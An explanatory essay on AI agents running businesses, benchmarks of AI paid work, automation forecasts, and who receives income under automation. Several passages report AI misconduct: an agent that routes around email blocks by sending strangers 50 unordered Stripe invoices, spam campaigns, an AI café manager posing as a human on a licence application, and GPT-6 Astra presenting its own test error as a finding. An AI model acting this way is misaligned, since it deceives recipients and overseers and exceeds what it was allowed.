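One agent, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered paid reviews of public software projects. When email services began to block its messages, it used the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices itself, to send strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in total, for work they had not ordered. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent out repeated offers to rewrite their CVs. Bottleneck Labs learned of the invoices when recipients complained about spam. It then stopped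 both agents and cancelled the invoices. On the scale of autonomy levels, its staff were observers who could switch the agents off.

The agents spent about $360 on their businesses, while the AI models cost about $2,800 to run. The models therefore cost about $400 per agent for three days, or nearly $50,000 a year at that rate, even though almost every agent paused itself for most of the trial. One did nothing for more than 40 hours. At these prices, an agent has to bring in roughly what a modestly paid worker earns before its owner makes any profit.

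### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs also began a much longer trial in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, food and cards. Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, manages the shop. The company's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 to build a profitable business. Luna chose the stock, hired contractors and interviewed about 20 job applicants. Observer reports that Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

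After four months the shop had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had earlier estimated monthly costs of $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. The rent alone is about as much as the shop earns, and the founders agreed to it before Luna took over. Without a similar shop under a human manager for comparison, we can't tell how much of the loss Luna caused.

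Luna's treatment of staff is easier to judge. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna responded only with some version of "no worries". It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. News Anyway reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether this employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

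Three employees now open the shop, stock the shelves, watch for thieves and make up for Luna's lapses. One of them, Kaia Rivera, told The New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. Robots might eventually stock the shelves, but employees have to remind Luna of its own decisions only because it is an AI system with a poor memory.

A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm has had similar problems. Its AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but people pointed out that the eggs would explode. It also pretended to be a human employee when it applied for an alcohol licence. Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before a GPT model replaced it, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

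The most successful of these businesses, an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office, is also the simplest. It lost money at first, partly because staff talked the agent into steep discounts. After Andon Labs and Anthropic improved the system and added other agents, including an AI chief executive, the business became profitable and expanded to New York and London. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the agents running its vending machines choose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people can restock the machines for a fee. The customers work at AI companies and can't easily buy a snack elsewhere without leaving the building, which makes them a much easier market than a shopping street.

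### Long simulations and short trials

A simulation can test an agent over a longer period without upsetting real customers. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. The agent cannot see the preferences of the company's 26 customer groups, so it has to infer them from sales, cancellations and complaints while rivals improve their products and the economy changes.

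Most models struggled, and many went bankrupt. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best run with more than $1 million, and none of them did so consistently. No model matched a simple program that uses no AI model. The program keeps prices fixed, advertises to a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. In an earlier version of the paper, three models beat this program, so the comparison is sensitive to the details of the test. The people who wrote the program also designed the simulated market, and may have had a good idea of which rules would work there. The three best models are all older than those in Andon Labs' December trial.

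Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to decide how customers respond, to avoid a weakness of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business. In Vending-Bench, an AI-simulated supplier can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark's successor, which lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. But an agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. Tests in real businesses avoid this problem, but nobody can rerun the same week with a different model. Andon Labs has therefore begun to copy the state of its real businesses into simulations and continue them from there.

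Short trials can still reveal large differences in behaviour. If Claude and Gemini had been equally good at making sales, a split as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming the sales were independent. The agents' spam, invented birth dates and refusals also appeared within three days.

Three days is too short a time to tell whether a business would eventually make money. A business pays for advertising at the start but needs months to build a good reputation and gain repeat customers. Most businesses that people start would probably also show a loss after 77 hours. Some of the December businesses sold Christmas services, for which demand would soon disappear. A short trial can also make an agent look better than it is. For example, a three-day trial could not have revealed that Luna's attendance policy would be useless months later because Luna had lost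 track of it.

### How much paid work AI can finish alone

Running a company combines many jobs, and AI can also be tested on them separately. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including logos, animations, data analysis, web applications and architectural plans. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human experts compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

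When the test began in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%. On 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af*. A single new model can quickly make such figures out of date.

The projects exclude physical work, direct contact with clients and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Andon Labs' agents struggled with some of these things. An AI that can complete a project may still cost more than a freelancer. In July the testers allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If its successor spent the full $150 on every project and succeeded on 41.3% of them, each acceptable result would cost about $360, not counting the cost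 of checking which results were acceptable. That is more than the median freelancer's price but less than the average of $633.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an AI agent. The agent ranked the AI models well but put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, compared with the human judges' 6.3%. To inspect a three-dimensional model properly, a judge has to operate the same design software that the AI workers struggle with.

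Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet, and that every piece of work would still have needed correction. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that the newest models did not meet the standard either. But Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because AI could already do it. If Epoch AI keeps dropping tasks once models master them, models will keep falling short on the test even as its staff hand over more of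 their work.

AI companies are also trying to automate their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a model's training, but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to its research. Its agents did worse on longer tasks, but the Remote Labor Index found no such pattern in July, so the time a job takes a person is an unreliable guide to whether AI can do it.

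### Large goals that AI has reached

AI agents have solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but they can't make a profit selling funeral programmes. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an older problem about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

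The next table compares several large goals by who set them and how anyone can recognise success.

| Goal | Who set it | How to recognise success |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the Navier–Stokes problem | Mathematicians, who made it a prize problem in 2000 | A computer checks every step of the proof. |
| Train a better AI model with up to $200 | The designers of a test called FrontierML | The designers run the finished model and score it. |
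| Find a new enzyme system | Anthropic, though people dispute how closely its staff guided the search | Comparing DNA can show that it is new, but not what it does. |
| Improve the programming language Python | A programmer, Armin Ronacher | An experienced programmer studies the code. |
| Make a profit | Andon Labs, which left the choice of business to the agents | The bank balance grows, if enough customers buy. |

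A bank balance is as easy to check as a proof, but agents can attempt a proof thousands of times without bothering anyone and discard the failures. A failed business idea wastes advertising money and customers' patience, and it may take months to fail. Being able to retry quickly and with little waste may therefore matter as much as having a clear test.

The results from FrontierML support this explanation. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes 21 tasks in which agents get $10, $50 or $200 and a few test examples to build an AI model for a given purpose. Stronger agents reliably build better models with more money, so they can spend capital productively when they can measure the result as they go.

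*Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a test with a goal that was harder to measure. Ronacher let GPT-6 Astra organise its own team of agents to build a version of Python with two new features. After 35 hours and about four billion tokens, it had written a lot of code but nothing of value. This was one programmer's weekend experiment, so it is weak evidence about what a better set-up could achieve.

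It can also be hard to tell how much of a success is due to the agents. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that a team there had already made essentially the same finding and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations. In a similar dispute over Navier–Stokes, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted a method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

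Neither dispute affects whether the result is correct, because a proof checker confirms the mathematics regardless of who thought of the method. But if people chose the promising approach, the agents needed more direction than their number and speed suggest. In all of these cases, people also decided that the problem was worth solving.

### Factories and robots

Factories have run for long periods without production workers since well before today's AI. Press reports in 2003 described a plant run by the Japanese company Fanuc where robots built about 50 other robots a day and could work unattended for up to 30 days. In 2012 The New York Times reported on a Philips factory in Drachten, the Netherlands, where 128 robot arms made electric shavers. The factory still had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China. Ansteel's ore plant also still needs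 staff in its remote control centre.

Automated factories work best when the machines repeat the same movements on identical parts. People handle the work that varies, such as repairs, faulty materials and changes of product. Companies hope that humanoid robots can take on more of this work because the robots can use tools and spaces designed for people.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz. The robot worked on live production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If that rate applies to each part, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in an eight-hour shift would fail with 40 of them. A person who needed a minute to correct each failure could look after about 12 such robots. That would remove most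 of the human work on this task, though a single dropped part could lose far more than a minute of production if it stopped the line.

Such work is harder for general-purpose AI models. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports on a test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks. All nine models could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, but they mainly struggled with grasping objects. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack.

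A machine can do a job long before it is worth using, as a test by the research group Robocurve shows. The group had Astra stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms. At first it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average AI cost of $164. Better control software raised this to ten out of ten and cut the time to four minutes and the cost to $12.72. That is still about $190 an hour for something a person can do in seconds. But the cost fell by more than 90% with the same AI model, so today's price is a poor guide to what robots will cost in a few years.

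### Start-ups with almost no staff

Some founders now use AI agents instead of hiring people. The Irish Times describes a start-up that already had a drug in animal testing but no employees. According to an investor, Helena Gagern, AI agents drove the choice of disease, the research and the design of the trial. The biotechnology founders Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch have let an agent manage the building of a laboratory. It controls a budget of about $500,000, buys the instruments and instructs the contractors.

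These companies have few employees, but they still rely on people. Contractors help build the laboratory, and somebody has to look after the animals in the drug tests. An official count of a company's staff would leave out all of this work and much of what the founders do. At a London start-up, two partners each watch five screens of agents at work. One of them says the pace is exhausting because people have to keep checking the results and assigning new tasks.

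Vincent Huguet, who co-founded a platform for freelancers, expects many of these start-ups to hire people eventually. He thinks AI raises every company to the same basic standard, so a company's team will distinguish it from competitors. New companies may also need good salespeople to reach clients who receive many AI-written messages. This could change as AI improves, but it fits the experience of Bottleneck Labs, whose agents sent thousands of emails and won no customers.

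AI may be helping more people start companies. In the 15 years to 2019, Americans filed an average of fewer than 80,000 applications a week to form new businesses, according to official figures. Since ChatGPT's release, the weekly number has almost always been above 100,000. But the rise could have other causes, and an application does not show whether a business ever made a sale or how many people it needed.

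### When full automation might come

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. AI might do all remote work before it can run a profitable company alone, and robots might take longer still to do all physical work. Even then, using machines for everything might be too expensive.

The Remote Labor Index shows how uncertain forecasts can be even for one narrow kind of work. The Center for AI Safety says that the best score doubles every three months. At that rate, AI would complete every project by about March 2027. But the same results also support a much slower forecast. Between July and November, the share of projects that the best model failed fell from 84.2% to 58.7%, a drop of about 30%. If that share keeps falling by 30% every four months, AI will still fail a fifth of the projects in November 2027 and 7% a year later. Percentages usually rise more slowly as they near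 100, which favours the slower forecast, but one new model recently more than doubled the record.

Some well-known forecasters expect very rapid change. In November 2026 METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, published a report on how far AI is speeding up its own development. Zvi reports in *AI #194* that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo afterwards made 2027 his main scenario for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build much better ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said there was a "material risk" of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much in response to the report. In *AI #195*, he writes that AI could do all remote work within a year, but also might not.

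Forecasts about whole occupations have been much more cautious. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view. The survey predates most of the progress in AI agents, so the same researchers might give earlier dates today.

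An intelligence explosion in 2027 would not by itself replace human labour everywhere, because the economy would still need enough chips, power stations and robots to use the new knowledge. On the earlier estimates, AI chips would not match the computing capacity of all human brains until between about 2032 and 2039. Much better AI could bring that date forward by building chips and robots faster, or by finding ways to do the same work with far less computing.

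## How much of the income goes to firms and their owners

In models such as Restrepo's, capital ends up with nearly all the income once machines can do every task. Capital's share alone doesn't determine who gains, because capital income includes several kinds of payment that go to different people, and customers can gain without receiving any income.

Suppose a machine costs $1,000 and loses a fifth of its value each year, and its owner could earn 5% by investing elsewhere. The machine is worth buying only if it brings in at least $250 a year: $200 to replace what wears out and $50 as a normal return. If a shortage lets the owner charge $400 a year, the extra $150 is a rent, which is income earned only because the machine is scarce. Manufacturers can end this shortage by building more machines, but nobody can build more land, so a rent on land can last. If one company owns all the machines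 and keeps the price at $400 by holding some back, the extra $150 is a monopoly profit. A customer who would have paid up to $600 gains $200 when the price is $400 and $350 when it is $250, but this gain doesn't count as anyone's income.

Much of the income that does not go to workers covers worn-out equipment and taxes rather than profit. In the United States, equipment replacement takes nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income and taxes take about 10 cents, according to a Tax Foundation estimate in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026). After these deductions, profits, interest and rents have risen from about 17% of income in 2000 to 22.6%. Replacing equipment would cost more in an economy that ran on AI chips. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites an estimate that these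 chips lose 30% of their value a year, compared with a traditional rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital generally.

### Following $100 through the supply chain

In this invented example, a customer pays $100 for automated bookkeeping. The seller buys AI from a model developer, the developer rents computers from a data centre, and the data centre pays for chips, electricity and land. The costs of all these stages, including a normal return for each, total $55. The columns below show who receives the customer's $100, depending on what is scarce.

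| Recipient | Only one developer has a good enough model | Many good models, too few chips | Plenty of chips, too little power and land | Nothing is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Model developer | $60 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Data centre | $15 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Chip maker | $10 | $55 | $10 | $10 |
| Owners of energy and land | $5 | $5 | $50 | $5 |
| Price to the customer | $100 | $100 | $100 | $55 |

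A developer with the only good model can charge $100 for a service that costs it $55 to provide. If rivals match the model, the price stays at $100, because at $55 more people would want the service than the existing chips can serve. Developers bid against one another for chips until the chip makers receive the extra $45. If chip makers expand production but power stations and building sites then run short, the $45 goes to the owners of energy and land. Customers receive it, through a lower price, only when no stage of production is scarce. In practice, each shortage would limit output by a different amount, so the price would also change as the shortage moved from one stage to another.

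The labour share is a poor guide to these differences. Suppose $11 of the $55 in costs pays wages. If the customer pays $100, labour receives 11% of the price, whichever company keeps the remaining $45. If the price falls to $55, labour's share rises to 20%, although no worker earns more. Workers who buy bookkeeping do benefit as customers from the lower price.

Trammell and Patel expect most of the profits from AI to go to the owners of things that complement it, as happened with earlier technologies. Railways, for example, made more money for people who traded goods that trains could carry cheaply than for the railways' owners.

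### Where the profit went in 2026

So far the chip stage has been very profitable. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Of every $100 its customers spent, about $25 covered the cost of the products, $8 covered operating expenses such as research and sales, and $67 was operating profit. Net income was $65.3 billion.

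The model developer Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the quarter to September and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It lost about $3 on every $100 of sales, after making about $8 in the previous quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost about $10 billion, or $59 of every $100 of sales. Anthropic attributed much of the loss to $5 billion of compute bought through short-term deals, which cost significantly more than long contracts. The example would lead us to expect this when many developers compete for scarce computers.

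Anthropic's operating costs include work on future models, so the loss does not mean that it loses money on each customer. It still had a margin of about 15% on its adjusted measure, down from 19%. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that sales were also growing more slowly.

Developers compete strongly, at least on quality. On 3 December the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, and the main open-weight models have generally been two to six months behind at release. A developer therefore usually has a few months to charge extra for a given level of ability before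 customers can get it from an open model.

Many customers will still pay for the best model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models. Mozilla found open models close to the leaders at 30% to 60% of the price. Yet closed providers took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models there were open, so open models' share of revenue may have grown.

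A free model still has to run on computers. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3, an earlier version, lists at least 64 AI chips, which few people who download the model could afford. So cheaper models can increase demand for chips and give chip makers a larger share of what customers spend.

Nvidia in turn depends on its suppliers. Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and long contracts for memory chips account for most of the latest increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after product costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). That drop would cost Nvidia about $4 billion on its forecast revenue of $130 billion.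 Some of that money may be going to memory makers, though the cost of starting to produce a new generation of chips could also lower the margin.

Some of the profit may also turn out to be a transfer between investors. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that its annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such spending. If competition keeps prices too low for that, Anthropic's investors will have funded part of what its customers received and its suppliers earned.

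### What America's record-low labour share includes

American employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Gross domestic income is all the income earned from production in the country, about $33 trillion a year. The share peaked at about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is likely to be the first year since at least 1929 in which it is below half. The Tribune gives 53.0% for the same quarter, but that is a narrower measure, labour's share of output in nonfarm businesses.

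Domestic corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2% of income, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. About 37% of income is neither employees' pay nor corporate profit. It includes the cost of worn-out equipment, some taxes, and the income of landlords, lenders and unincorporated businesses. Some of what counts as profit is really pay, such as the earnings that partners in law firms and hedge funds often receive as a share of the firm's profits.

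Part of the rise in profits comes from building AI rather than from replacing workers with it. Nvidia's operating profit is running at about $310 billion a year. If all of it counted as earned in the US, it would be about 0.9% of US income, or more than a fifth of the 4.2-point rise in the profit share since the pandemic. Nvidia's customers spread the cost of its chips over several years, so much of that cost will reduce their profits later.

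The economist Loukas Karabarbounis suggests that AI may also be lowering the labour share because it can do some tasks of highly paid workers, who may then find jobs at lower salaries. But the share has been falling since the 1970s, and economists also blame foreign competition, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very large firms. The 2026 figures are therefore consistent with automation lowering the share, but they do not show how much of the decline it caused.

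### Why inequality might grow without limit

If everyone owned the same amount of capital, incomes would be equal even with a labour share of zero. Trammell and Patel expect extreme inequality because ownership is very unequal and full automation would remove a force that has limited inherited fortunes.

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich keep pulling further ahead because they save more of their income and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. As owners build more machines for each worker, an extra machine becomes less useful and an extra worker becomes more useful, so saving by the rich lowers the return on capital and raises wages. They compare capital to oases in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if all of them keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits.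 Albrecht also notes, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are too low for the rich to keep pulling ahead in the way Piketty describes.

Once machines can replace workers, adding machines no longer requires adding workers, so the return on capital can stay high. Suppose two families each own $1 million and live on what it earns. One earns 10% a year and saves 80% of that, so its wealth grows by 8% a year. The other earns 8% and saves half, so its wealth grows by 4%.

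| After | Thrifty family | Other family | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | $47 million | $7.1 million | 7 to 1 |
| 100 years | $2.2 billion | $51 million | 44 to 1 |
| 200 years | $4.8 trillion | $2.6 billion | 1,900 to 1 |

The ratio of the thrifty family's wealth to the other family's never stops growing. Both families become rich, but a family that starts with nothing has no fortune to grow. In the past, a family with nothing could work, and the thrifty family's investments would have raised the wages it earned. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

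Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same and one when a single person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. These poorer households hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their homes, which AI would not make more productive. Small savers also have little access to start-ups, which may grow fastest. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

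Even if everybody then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. This forecast is more secure than the forecast of an endless spiral because it depends mainly on who owns shares when automation arrives, while the spiral also requires some families to save more or earn more for generations.

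In the past, heirs often spent their inheritance, and new entrepreneurs overtook old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. Trusts can stop heirs from spending the money, and if AI systems found the new companies, the profits will go to whoever already owns the systems. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to combine imported equipment with underused labour. Governments could stop wealth from becoming more concentrated by taxing capital, which Trammell and Patel favour.

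The published replies question different parts of this argument. TBPN Digest's *AI inequality and the 22nd century* (2026) summarises a response by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who asks whether inequality matters if robots make everything people want, though he notes that people care about their relative position even amid abundance. His objection concerns how bad the outcome would be and does not dispute the forecast. The digest also reports that Samuel Hammond expects human-centred services to keep their value. If so, labour might keep a large share of income, and wages could still limit the spiral. In a footnote they later added to the essay, Trammell and Patel argue that machines need not copy such services exactly, as long as customers accept a machine-made alternative as a fairly close substitute.

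Zvi's *Dos Capital* objects to the assumptions, and complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on false assumptions that go unstated. One that matters particularly here is that today's owners will keep their property. In a comment on the essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they probably will not. Rapid change would create new kinds of capital that AI systems understand better than people do, so human investors would miss the best opportunities and their share of capital would fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel assume instead that the best AI advisers will invest on their owners' behalf. If the comment is right, the heirs of today's rich will not inherit everything, but other people's descendants will not do any better.

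The owners of land might also gain more than the owners of machines. Owners of natural resources receive about 5% of the world's income today. Trammell and Patel expect this share to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually cover the planet. Patient savers could still profit by buying land early.

### When machines can pay for more machines

Restrepo's model does not specify who saves the money that automation requires. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when automation can finance itself.

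In their model workers both produce things and save part of their pay, which helps to finance new machines. Automation that reduces total pay can therefore cut off some of the money it needs. It also creates what Edhan and Hellman call artificial labour, AI and robots that work as people do but that investors can own and multiply. The owners of artificial labour save part of its income. *Automation breakaway* occurs when the saving from machines' income alone covers the investment required, so that

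B = s_K × Y_K + s_A × Y_A − T ≥ 0.

Y_K is the income from ordinary capital and Y_A is the income from artificial labour. Owners save a fraction s_K of the first and s_A of the second. T is the minimum investment needed to maintain the existing machines and technology and to automate further tasks at a required pace. In the invented example below, owners save 40% of the income from machines and workers save 10% of their pay.

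| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 96 |
| Workers' pay | 40 | 19.2 |
| Income from ordinary capital | 30 | 28.8 |
| Income from artificial labour | 30 | 48 |
| Saving from machines' income | 24 | 30.7 |
| Investment required | 26 | 30 |
| Surplus, B | −2 | 0.7 |

At first the machines' income leaves a gap of 2, which takes half of the workers' savings to fill. More automation closes the gap, even though output falls, because so much income moves from workers to the owners of artificial labour. Edhan and Hellman prove that automation can strengthen breakaway in this way while making the economy less productive. It is less clear why firms would choose such automation, because the model takes the required pace as given rather than deriving it from what firms would find profitable.

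An economy that reaches breakaway stays there only if each further step of automation adds at least as much to saving as to the required investment. In the simplest version of the paper's model, automating at a given pace costs twice as much when people do 5% of tasks as when they do 10%, and ten times as much when they do 1%. Automating the last few tasks could therefore depend on workers' savings again, unless the required pace slows as the tasks run out.

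Breakaway does not determine what happens to pay. If the set of automated tasks stays the same, more artificial labour raises total pay when the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human labour is below 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share of income, and lowers it when the elasticity is above 1/α. If α is a third, the threshold is 3.

The number of jobs may fall later than the number of human tasks. Edhan and Hellman assume that a job needs a person until machines can do all of its core tasks. If every job has ten core tasks, and each task is equally likely to be automated independently of the others, 40% of jobs still need a person when machines can do 95% of tasks, and just under 10% do when machines can do 99%. Near full automation, total pay can shrink to nothing while average pay in the remaining jobs stays the same or rises.

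Workers can therefore still be needed as savers after they have stopped mattering much as producers, or the reverse. Investors may also stop using workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect pay to fall and want to prepare.

The model sorts saving by type of income, not by person, which limits what it can show about who gains. If a nurse's pension fund owns robots, saving from the robots' income counts as machine saving. An economy could therefore reach breakaway whether a few families owned all the machines or everybody owned an equal share. Edhan and Hellman also hold saving rates fixed and do not estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway. Among today's companies, Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in one quarter through dividends and share buybacks, while Anthropic is preparing to raise money from the public.

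### A share of the profits without a say

Investors who help pay for automation do not necessarily get to direct it. An ordinary share gives its owner part of the company's profits and a vote on how to run it, but a company can separate these rights. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and updated its figures in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Fortune described the proposed structure in October.

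| Holder | Claim on profits | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | In proportion to their shares | Almost none |
| The seven co-founders, through a jointly held company | Depends on how much other stock they own | One special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors |
| Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | May not directly hold company stock | Elect a majority of the board |

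Someone who bought every share on the market could not outvote the founders on most matters. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would greatly reduce their income from the company but not their power over it. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the jointly held company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

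Trammell and Patel want capital to be widely owned, partly because they think this would keep power widely distributed. The separation of profits from control weakens that argument. If every American received an equal number of Anthropic's public shares, each would have the same claim on the profits, but the founders and trustees would still decide what the company built and whom it sold to.

Companies could also affect when the public received any money, because they do not have to pay out profits as they earn them. Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in its latest quarter and announced a dividend of 25 cents. It spent far more on buying back its shares, which can raise the value of the rest, but a shareholder who needs cash for rent has to sell some. A family that lived on dividends from automated companies would depend on these decisions every quarter.

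## What governments can claim, and whether they still need workers

A government could tax automated production and share the proceeds among families, giving them a steadier income than dividends would. But most rich countries now raise much of their revenue from wages, which automation would shrink. The table shows what the US federal government collected from October 2025 to July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

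| Source | Billions of dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,369 | 53% |
| Social insurance, mainly payroll taxes | 1,523 | 34% |
| Corporate income taxes | 293 | 7% |
| Customs duties | 154 | 3% |
| Everything else | 147 | 3% |

Individual income taxes fall on dividends as well as pay, so withheld taxes, most of which employers take out of pay, are a closer measure of how much the government depends on wages. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) reports that withheld taxes made up two-thirds of federal revenue from October to April.

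Suppose employees' share of national income halved from its current 49.6% while total income stayed the same. Withheld taxes would fall by about $1.9 trillion a year, and about $8.2 trillion of income would move from workers to owners. A 23% tax on that income would replace the lost revenue, but corporate income tax currently brings in only about 8% of companies' pre-tax profits. At that rate, the government would still lose about $1.25 trillion, nearly a quarter of its revenue. The actual loss would be smaller, because shareholders also pay tax on dividends and share sales.

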